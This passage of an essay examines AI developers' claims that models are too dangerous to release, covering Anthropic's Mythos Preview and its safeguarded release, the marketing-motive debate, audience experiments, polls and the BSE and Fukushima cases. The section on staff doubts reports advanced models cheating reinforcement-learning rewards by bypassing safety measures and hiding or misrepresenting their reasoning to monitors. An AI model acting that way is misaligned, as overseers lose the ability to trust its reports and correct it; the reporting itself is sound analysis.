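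Anthropic offered far more evidence than OpenAI had. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The researchers also asked Mythos Preview to turn known flaws in Firefox into working attacks. It succeeded 181 times, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, published in May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained that they had worried most about the model's ability to combine such pieces into complete attacks.

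Outsiders couldn't check most of the flaws, because over 99% were still unpatched and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They offered two partial substitutes for outside checks. Security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Anthropic also published hashes, which are short codes computed from documents that describe the undisclosed flaws. Changing even one letter of a document would change its code, so when Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can confirm that the company already had it in April.

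Neither substitute is complete. Anthropic paid the contractors, and it sent them the most severe flaws first, so the 198 reports aren't a random sample of the thousands. A hash proves that a document existed by a certain date, but the flaw the document describes could still be trivial.

The most direct independent check on the model's abilities was AISI's simulated attack on a company network. The Decoder cites Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, as further independent confirmation. He said that AI-written security reports had been obviously wrong until "the world switched" about a month earlier. But he was talking about AI tools in general, so his experience is evidence that they had improved, but not much evidence of how far ahead Mythos Preview was. The software developer Simon Willison considered the security risks credible and the restriction a reasonable trade-off, though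 he also said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz.

Anthropic gave 11 launch partners, including Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, access to the model so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers got comparable tools. It gave access for the same purpose to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

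### The release in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had recently considered existing safeguards insufficient for such a model. Marcus wrote more bluntly in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic had "tacked some guardrails on, and pushed it out the door", and that Mythos was suddenly no longer too dangerous to release.

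Anthropic's position in April was roughly that the model was too dangerous to offer to the public without safeguards against hacking while most of the flaws the model had found remained unpatched. Releasing a version with safeguards is compatible with that position only if the conditions have changed enough. Marcus would be right that Anthropic had taken back its claim if the company had simply called the model too dangerous to release.

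- Dangerous without these safeguards. Fable 5 passes risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, told Axios that staff and outside testers had tried to defeat the safeguards before release, and that the company had been "deliberately more conservative" at launch.
- Dangerous for these users. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 alongside Fable 5. It uses the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and only organisations that already had access to Mythos Preview could use it. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals who qualify.
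- Dangerous until these flaws are fixed. Anthropic had promised to report on the repairs within 90 days, which gave it until early July. It could therefore release Fable 5 before it had to show how many flaws its partners had fixed.

Anthropic's earlier statement made the speed of the change harder to understand. In a post about expanding Project Glasswing, which still treated general access as a future step, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built strong enough safeguards. Readers could reasonably ask what Anthropic had built since. Anthropic could answer that by comparing how often attackers got past the old and new guardrails, but not by merely saying it had added guardrails.

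According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), a US government directive soon forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By 29 June Mythos was back for a limited group, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had credited the company with "significant progress". The White House had also asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, objected that restricting access to the best American models would undercut the country's strategy in a global race. The directive shows that Anthropic was no longer the only one judging Fable 5's safeguards, though it doesn't by itself show that they had failed.

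### The charge that danger sells

In April 2026, two weeks after the Mythos announcement, Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" on the Core Memory podcast episode *The Great Reset At OpenAI*. According to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, he compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then offers selected customers a shelter for $100 million. Anthropic had actually announced that it would give its partners $100 million in credit. But they would have to pay once the credit ran out, so his suspicion that the programme could win customers was fair.

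Altman also said that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group, and that fear was probably the most effective way to justify it. He conceded that some safety concerns were legitimate and that very dangerous models would need to be released differently. In August OpenAI slowed the release of its GPT-6 Astra over a possible Critical rating. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip". Altman could answer that he had allowed for such cases, but he would then need a reason to think Mythos wasn't one of them.

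Marcus thinks some of Anthropic's founders had done this before. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark co-wrote OpenAI's GPT-2 post before they helped start Anthropic. Marcus calls their routine "scare, hype, release", and notes that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the Mythos announcement.

The sequence is consistent with caution as well as a publicity trick, because a careful developer would also issue a warning, build safeguards and then release the model. A valuation can rise because the warning excites investors or because the model is very capable. Marcus also writes that the same people have repeated the routine for seven years, but this overlooks most of that period. According to The Decoder, the industry largely stopped withholding models after GPT-2 and released them with safeguards instead.

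His point about incentives has better support. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* describes two weeks in which both companies issued warnings, released their most powerful models and filed confidentially to go public. But danger is awkward to advertise. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how the two companies had to convince investors of their growth while assuring governments that their models weren't an unacceptable risk. Investors may like to hear that a model finds flaws no human could, but they have less reason to welcome news that its makers can't control it.

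In 2023, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were stoking fears of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Lobbyists could then use those fears to argue for laws that would damage open-source developers. Once a developer has published a model, it can't withdraw the copies or stop people from removing the safeguards. A law that required such control would suit a company that runs its models on its own servers and might put an open-source rival out of business.

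This would be regulatory capture, in which established companies obtain rules that serve them at the public's expense. Some evidence from 2026 counts against it. The US government's June restrictions applied to Anthropic and OpenAI themselves, and California's SB 53 puts its main duties on large developers. But Project Glasswing gave some of the world's richest technology companies early use of a powerful tool, while most smaller firms had to wait. That was an advantage, whatever Anthropic intended, though there may have been good reasons for it, since Microsoft's software runs on far more computers than a start-up's.

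### Alexander's reply

In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander rejected all of these stories as "clearly false". The first of his three arguments is that AI experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites the AI Impacts survey, whose respondents he describes as mostly academics without company ties. He also cites former insiders who suffered for speaking out, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

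Alexander also mentions Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried, so running an AI company doesn't lead everyone to warn that AI is dangerous.

The second argument is that Amodei and Altman were already voicing fears about AI in the 2010s. In October 2013, Amodei discussed the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity in a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. He didn't work in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said in an interview that he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped they would cooperate. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence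 of humanity".

These dates are strong evidence against the idea that executives invented the fear to sell their products. But companies could still use a sincere fear as marketing. They can choose when to publish a warning, how dramatic to make it and which journalists to brief, without saying anything their leaders disbelieve. Ng's complaint could also still be right, because a sincere worry can lead to a law that shuts out competitors.

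Alexander's evidence is also mostly about extinction, while Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly out of concern about hacking. Amodei could have been right to worry about superintelligence in 2013 even if he misjudged how many attackers would use a particular model in 2026. Hinton's and Bengio's concern about future AI is little help in deciding whether Anthropic needed to restrict access for nine weeks.

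Alexander's third argument is that such plots would be incredibly dumb. A company that keeps calling its industry lethal will plausibly attract regulators and frighten customers. But companies try risky publicity, and some of it works, so this argument is weaker than the argument based on dates.

### How much a motive matters

A developer that calls its own model too dangerous to release may stand to gain commercially from the claim. The claim may still be true, and outsiders can check it by asking the developer to demonstrate the danger. If the developer sincerely believes the model is dangerous but can't demonstrate it, its sincerity gives them little evidence that the claim is true.

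A developer's motives affect how informative a warning is before anyone has tested it. Suppose one in five of a company's new models is too dangerous to release without safeguards. If the company warns about 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the others, a model it warns about has a 69% chance of being dangerous. If it instead warns about 90% of all its models because warnings attract customers, the chance stays at 20%. Its warnings then carry no information, even though just as many of its models are dangerous.

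Altman and Marcus therefore give readers a reason to discount Anthropic's word, and Alexander gives them a reason to discount it less. Neither reason changes what the model can do. OpenAI seems to have been sincere in its GPT-2 post, since it published its doubts along with its fears, but the misuse it feared didn't appear in its six-month review.

### Doubts among staff

On 24 November 2026, Axios published a warning that Anthropic and OpenAI had not chosen to make. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates. Some of them are outside the companies, so calling them "two dozen employees" would misquote the report.

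The sources described two main problems. First, developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards for passing tests. More capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, including by bypassing safety measures. Second, developers have relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or give the people monitoring them a misleading version.

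Some insiders thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. The article's headline, "models too powerful to ever release", represents only the more pessimistic group's view.

This warning is harder to dismiss as marketing, because some of the sources accused their own executives of being out of touch and feared that they would choose profits over safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price for the first time on the same day, in premarket trading. Nobody has shown that the report caused the fall, but the fall does not support the theory that warnings of danger always help sales.

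The report, however, is weak evidence about the models. Readers don't know which models the sources meant, how often the failures occurred, or what share of the staff "many" represents. Also, not every unreleased model is withheld because its developer considers it too dangerous. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic described a "Model 2" that it used heavily but had no plans to release, and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never intends to sell.

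In the replies that Mills published, neither company denied the central claim. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a fair objection to the phrase "too dangerous to release". Unreleased models took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Withholding a model keeps it from criminals who would have bought access, but it doesn't protect anyone from what the model does while the company trains, tests or uses it.

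### How an outsider can judge the claim

People without access to the model can judge a warning better if it comes with published tests, outside replication and stated conditions, and if the speaker loses something by giving it. The three warnings differ on all four points.

| | GPT-2, 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Staff doubts, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published tests | Writing samples and language scores, but no measure of misuse | Counts of flaws and working attacks, with most details hidden until repairs | None |
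| Outside replication | Five groups rebuilt the model | AISI tested it, and software maintainers patched some of the flaws | None |
| Stated conditions | A public review after six months | Better safeguards before general access | The sources disagree about whether a solution exists |
| Cost to the speaker | Small, as OpenAI did not yet sell access to its models | Delayed sales, credits and donations | Possible loss of a job for employees who spoke |

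A sacrifice is good evidence for a claim only if the speaker would have been unwilling to make it for a false one. Anthropic's $100 million in credits is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company was giving away its own service, and the recipients might become customers at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Giving up sales to the general public for nine weeks is stronger evidence, especially since the company's policy didn't require it. But if Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone, it had a commercial reason to limit sales anyway.

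The conditions a company sets for release matter most when it later wants to release the model. They should be specific enough for others to tell whether the company has met them. "Until we have better safeguards" lets Anthropic decide for itself whether it has met the condition. Others could check a condition like "until outside testers have failed to obtain a working attack in 1,000 attempts", although experts would have to argue about whether 1,000 is enough.

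The simplest way to improve on the November claims would be for the sources to testify. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK. A named witness could tell Congress which model failed which test, and lawmakers could ask the company for the records.

Outsiders have more trouble checking the opposite claim, that a model has become safe enough to release. AISI could not verify how well the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked before OpenAI released the model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's assurance that they worked. A company that withholds a model and then releases it with safeguards makes both claims, and outside testers need access to the finished product to judge whether it is safe enough.

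## What audiences take from AI warnings

Gary Marcus, Philip Ball and the editors of *Nature* have all argued that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a similar complaint from the Washington Post, in which critics said people who fear an AI apocalypse obsess "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others". This argument includes a prediction about how audiences react, which two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested in 2024.

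### Whether extinction headlines distract people

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned most participants to read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines described AI as a threat to human existence, another's covered present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third's covered benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

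Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from present harms came in the second experiment, where those who read them rated the impact of these harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the 69 hypotheses they had registered across the three experiments, this result just missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.051).

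In the third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. This experiment provides better evidence because more people took part and each rated every statement about present harms instead of just one. A 95% interval calculated from the published p-value runs from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is compatible with a slight distraction but not with one as large as 0.42.

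In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says respondents were "much more worried" about present risks than about future catastrophes. The main ratings don't quite show that, because they measured perceived capability, likelihood and impact rather than worry. Respondents thought existential catastrophes were less likely than present harms, but people can worry a great deal about a disaster they consider unlikely. Respondents also rated the two kinds of harm about equally on impact, which is surprising if one of them includes human extinction. The scale may partly explain this, since someone who gives mass unemployment a 9 can rate extinction only one point higher.

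The experiments are good evidence that reading a few extinction headlines doesn't make people care much less about bias or lost jobs. They can't show the effect of a year of such headlines, and they don't test Jack Stilgoe's fear, which was about lawmakers. A reader can rate every harm as serious, but a parliamentary committee has limited time to examine them. Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Critics who think extinction is crowding other subjects out of legislatures would need to count hearings, bills and research grants.

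### What it means for a message to perform well

A test of campaign messages seems to suggest the opposite. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded that existential risk was the worst of six themes for mobilising the public, while jobs and children were the best. The other themes were inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025, testing three short messages on each theme.

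Each person saw 15 screens with four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling one on each. The researchers wanted to learn which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. But a message "performed" well if people chose it over the others on a screen, and the test didn't record whether anyone acted.

This method ranks the themes, so one has to come last even if all 18 messages are rousing. It can't show whether the extinction messages made people more willing to act than no message at all, so Trippenbach and colleagues go too far in calling such messages "ineffective". They also say in the abstract that existential risk was the lowest-performing theme in every demographic group, although they report that it came fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

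Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message can pull down a whole theme's score. The mental health theme scored poorly largely because of "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without that message, the theme's average was about zero, meaning people picked the other two as best and worst about equally often. The extinction messages might also have done better with different wording, though a message's theme generally mattered more than its persuasive tactic.

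People in the researchers' focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own employment with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs could therefore score highest in the test but lead people to retrain rather than protest.

Trippenbach and colleagues openly want to mobilise people. They take the risk of extinction seriously, and hope that rules prompted by harm to children or workers, such as compulsory safety tests, will later help prevent catastrophes too. Nate Soares would object that this hides their real warning. The strategy is honest if the campaigners also care about jobs and children and say what else they hope the rules will do. The survey doesn't show whether saying so would lose them support.

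### Changing the style or the substance

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the effect of individual words. Anthropomorphic language describes a machine as if it were human. Critics say it makes AI seem more capable than it is and obscures who is responsible for it.

The researchers recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and analysed 815 responses, after excluding people who failed a reading test. Participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles, and answered questions again. Four groups read neutral explanations of either chatbot technology or recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy. Half of these readers got a version that described the technology in human terms, for example by saying that nobody fully understands how the models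 "think and make the decisions they do". The other half got a version without such language, which referred instead to "the mechanisms behind them".

The wording made little difference. Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, including whom people blamed for harm, whether they expected humans to lose control, and whether they thought AI was good for society. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. People who had read the human-like version were no more inclined to blame the AI itself. This is weak evidence against the worry that saying an AI "escaped" shifts responsibility away from the company that ran it. But the articles weren't about accidents, and one reading session can't show the effect of years of such language.

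A separate "Doomsday" group of 97 people read unedited extracts about severe risks from AI. One passage suggested that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons and added that the clock was ticking. Afterwards, they had a less positive view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The researchers measured the evidence for these shifts with Bayes factors. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if views of AI's effect on society had shifted than if they hadn't, and 37 times more probable if confidence in safety testing had shifted. Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence for a shift, not its size.

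The result for safety testing is less secure than the Bayes factor suggests. The researchers asked different questions before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, so the later questions may have drawn gloomier answers regardless of the reading. This problem largely cancels out when they compare two groups who answered the same questions, but the Doomsday result compares one group's answers before and after the reading. The shift on society is more convincing because they asked the same question both times.

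The evidence was inconclusive on whether the Doomsday articles made people more worried about losing control of AI. A frightening article can apparently make people view AI more negatively overall without clearly convincing them of the specific danger it describes.

An experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025 also changed the substance, using mock news articles that differed in far more than one word. Participants read articles that either praised AI's benefits and potential or set out the risks of developing it further. Which version they read strongly influenced their beliefs about AI and their support for its further development. But the difference between the groups could have arisen because the risks frightened one, because the benefits reassured the other, or both.

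### An hour of argument at Harvard

In March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard arguing that superintelligence could kill everyone. He then spent about 35 minutes discussing it with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

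The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. People chose from bands such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and each median is the midpoint of a band, so it can jump 20 points when a few people in the middle move up one band. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it, and 54 kept the same answer.

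The audience chose to attend, so they may have been unusually willing to believe Soares. About 180 people came, but roughly half are missing from the comparison, and anyone who walked out in irritation wouldn't have filled in the second survey. There was also no control group, such as people who spent the hour at a talk on something else and answered the same questions, so nobody can tell how much of the shift came from the arguments rather than from social pressure or having to think about the question twice.

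Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The groups are small and people rated their own familiarity after the event, but it's plausible that an argument changes people's minds most the first time they hear it. If so, a talk that impresses a new audience may have little effect on a public that has been hearing about AI and extinction for years.

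### Why the results seem to clash

In the Zurich experiments, extinction headlines increased belief in a catastrophe, while extinction messages came last in the campaign test. These findings are compatible because the researchers measured different responses. Suppose a nurse reads about extinction and raises her estimate of the chance from 1% to 5%. She may also become more concerned, but if her hospital is short of staff, she could still put AI near the bottom of her political priorities. She tells a pollster that she supports a new regulator, but she doesn't write to her representative because she's tired and doubts that anyone would read the letter.

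Trippenbach and colleagues report that many people worry about AI but give other problems higher priority. In various polls, around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. But in a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

People's beliefs about AI risk can also change without much change in the priority they give it. At the Harvard event, 93% of the matched respondents agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards. That measure had almost no room to rise, whatever the talk did to people's risk estimates. Support for a policy doesn't simply follow belief either. In Johanna's experiment, the article that raised perceived risk the most did not clearly win the most support for a regulator.

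Researchers know least about whether warnings lead people to act. Hoes and Gilardi measured petition signing as one of their 19 outcomes, which is closer to real behaviour than anything the Harvard organisers or Hou and colleagues recorded. But their test of distraction relies on the ratings, and signing a petition at the end of a paid survey takes much less effort than going to a town hall. Campaigners who say a message "works" should specify which of these outcomes it changed.

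### The polls of September 2026

Several pollsters surveyed the public about AI in the weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Quinnipiac University Poll asked about human survival in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reported a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported one by Reuters and Ipsos. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covered its own poll, and Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) described one for Politico by the research firm Public First. The headline numbers vary widely, mostly because the pollsters asked different questions.

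| Poll | What it asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, in Blaze Media | The risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most people worry |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | AI's effect on society now | 39% negative, 11% positive |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | The speed of AI's development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
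| Quinnipiac University Poll | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

Quinnipiac's total of 73% and Politico's 17% could both describe the same public. Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned about something that "could potentially" happen, so a person who gives extinction a 2% chance can reasonably say yes. Politico's strongest answer was that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. "Three in four Americans fear for human survival" and "one in six Americans expect AI to destroy humanity" are both defensible headlines, but would give readers very different ideas of public opinion.

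The Reuters/Ipsos figure of 39% is lower partly because the question was about the present. People who use AI happily at work can still fear what comes next. Half the respondents were also unsure or didn't answer, so the figure doesn't mean that 61% think AI is harmless.

Answers about policy varied with the options offered. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing it down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. Quinnipiac gave people four choices, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. Standards are easier to support than a pause, and the pollsters did not ask in these questions what people would give up in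 return.

Polls by Quinnipiac and CBS News both found that more people worried about humans using AI to do harm than about AI doing harm on its own. In Quinnipiac's poll, the split was 52% to 33%. People gave these answers even after a summer of news about AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems, so it seems unlikely that most people think of AI danger mainly as a robot uprising.

People can change what a poll means when they retell it. The AP-NORC survey asked whether AI was developing too fast, and found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, wrote that 70% of people under 30 "think the technology should be slowed". That appears to treat the view that AI is developing too fast as support for slowing it. Many probably want a slowdown, but some may think that one is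 impossible or fear that it would help China.

### What a month of warnings changed

Reuters/Ipsos also asked voters that autumn whether AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk, and 62% thought so, about the same share as in August 2025. In May 2023, about 6 in 10 Americans had already told Reuters/Ipsos that they saw AI as a threat to humanity, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023). Most likely, the warnings of September 2026 didn't win over many people who had previously rejected the idea.

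The warnings could still have had a large effect that this question missed. Because the question contains the word "could", someone who raised their estimate from 1% to 20% would have given the same answer both times. The total would also stay level if the warnings persuaded some people and put off an equal number of others, as Yoshua Bengio's remark about shouting might suggest. And if about 1,000 voters answered each time, sampling error alone could hide a change of around four percentage points.

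The dates are a further problem, because the two polls are thirteen months apart and a lot happened in that time besides Coxon's thread. Concern might have fallen by the summer and recovered in September, or it might have fallen in September without the warnings. Reuters/Ipsos asked a different question in polls closer together, and the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. That is the highest since the pollster began asking in March, but the rise could be chance if the August sample was about the same size as September's. Quinnipiac found little change since March in the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

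Two Quinnipiac polls don't establish that public concern about AI has surged, because they asked different questions. In 2023, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would help or threaten humanity, and 54% of Americans chose "threaten". In 2026, it asked how concerned people were about a threat to human survival, and 73% were concerned. The 19-point difference therefore doesn't measure a change in opinion. The Hill introduced a third wording when it began its report of the 2023 poll by saying that a majority believed AI "could be dangerous for humanity".

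In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of people said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. To learn how warnings affect people, pollsters would have to interview the same people before and after the next wave of warnings, and ask how likely they think the danger is, how they rank their political priorities and what they have done.

### Testing the word "dangerous"

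None of these experiments varied the word "dangerous" alone. Hou and colleagues kept the facts the same but changed many human-like phrases at once, and their Doomsday articles had different content altogether. In *The hype effect*, 622 Americans watched videos about AI with no hype, a little or a lot, but the experiment was about how credible scientists and journalists seem. Two German experiments in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* compared messages about risk with messages about progress. Ratings of signal words show how severe "danger" sounds on a label, which is a very different context from a news story about software.

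A direct test could use AISI's finding from April 2026. Researchers would randomly show people one of four versions:

- "After testers told it to attack, an AI model took over a simulated company network, which had no active defenders, in 3 of 10 attempts."
- The same sentence with "a dangerous AI model".
- The same sentence with "an advanced AI model", to check whether any impressive adjective would have the same effect.
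- The "dangerous" version, followed by "Here, 'dangerous' means that the model could help criminals break into weakly defended companies."

The most useful questions would test how accurately readers understood the finding. Did the model attack a real company? Did the test show that it could break into a well-defended bank? What does "dangerous" imply about the chance of an attack this year? The answers would show whether the word leads people to overstate the finding, and whether the definition corrects that. Researchers could then ask how worried people are and whether they trust the writer, and offer everyone a link to instructions for turning on automatic updates. Counting who opens the link would measure a small action instead of an intention.

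One word probably has a small effect, so the experiment would need many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two versions, researchers would need about 1,570 people for each version, or nearly 6,300 in all. With groups of 300, the size Johanna used, they would miss an effect that small about three times out of four. They should also repeat the test with claims about biological weapons and extinction, because "dangerous" may add little to a sentence that already mentions everyone dying.

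If "dangerous" made more people open the link without making them believe that the model had attacked a real company, a writer would have a good case for using it. If it did both, the writer would have to decide whether a few more updated computers were worth more people believing something false.

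## False reassurance and false alarm with earlier technologies

Most experiments on AI warnings follow people for an hour or less, so they can't show what happens when a warning or reassurance proves wrong years later, but the history of other technologies can. British ministers said beef was safe while some people were already carrying a fatal disease from it. Japanese regulators raised their rating of a nuclear accident after the worst was over. Geneticists paused their experiments over a danger that never appeared, and programmers repaired a fault so well that many people decided it had never been serious.

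### Mad cow disease

In November 1986 British government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle. Cattle caught it from feed that contained the remains of other cattle, and the government banned such feed in 1988. Nobody knew whether people could catch it from beef. The main reason to think they couldn't was that sheep had carried a similar disease, scrapie, for over 200 years without any known harm to people. In 1989 a working party under the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood judged BSE most unlikely to affect human health. It added that the implications would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong.

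Ministers repeated the judgement far more often than the caveat. In May 1990, after a cat had died of a similar disease, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. The chief medical officer said that everyone could eat British beef safely. By then the government had ordered slaughterhouses to remove the brain, spinal cord and other parts most likely to carry the infection. The claim that beef was safe therefore depended on slaughterhouses removing these parts properly, which some failed to do.

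On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten patients had a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE. The European Union banned exports of British beef a week later, and Britain later destroyed more than four million cattle. The new disease has killed 178 people in the UK. Many of them probably caught it before anyone had reason to suspect beef, so a franker warning in 1990 could not have saved them all.

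The BSE Inquiry (2000), under the judge Lord Phillips, found that the government had not lied. Ministers believed the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction. The inquiry still concluded that "this campaign of reassurance was a mistake", and that the public felt betrayed in March 1996. Judged by the evidence available at the time, Southwood's estimate was reasonable, but the statements of 1990 were complacent because they left out his caveat.

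The reassurance may also have made beef less safe. The BSE Inquiry found that nobody had told the people who had to carry out and enforce the precautions that BSE might be a risk to humans. A slaughterhouse worker who has heard that beef is safe has little reason to take care to remove all of the spinal cord.

AI companies make a similar claim when they release a model whose safety depends on filters. "This model is safe" leaves out the filters, and the staff who maintain the filters need to know what would happen if the filters failed. The new brain disease took about a decade to appear, but victims of an AI-assisted break-in may notice within days, so false reassurance about hacking should come to light much sooner. If somebody wrongly reassures the public about superintelligence, people may not survive to hold an inquiry.

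### Fukushima

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale in 1990 so that officials could quickly tell the public how serious an event was. It runs from 1 to 7, with 0 for events that don't matter for safety. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below, and level 7, a "major accident", has no upper limit. Officials rate an event on the harm to people and the environment, the damage inside the plant, and the failure of the plant's layers of defence, then use the highest of the three ratings.

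When the tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, Japan's regulators knew that the reactors were overheating but not how much radioactive material was escaping, partly because instruments had failed. They provisionally rated the accident at level 4, and on 18 March they raised it to 5, the level of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On 12 April they raised it to 7, which only the Chernobyl accident had reached before.

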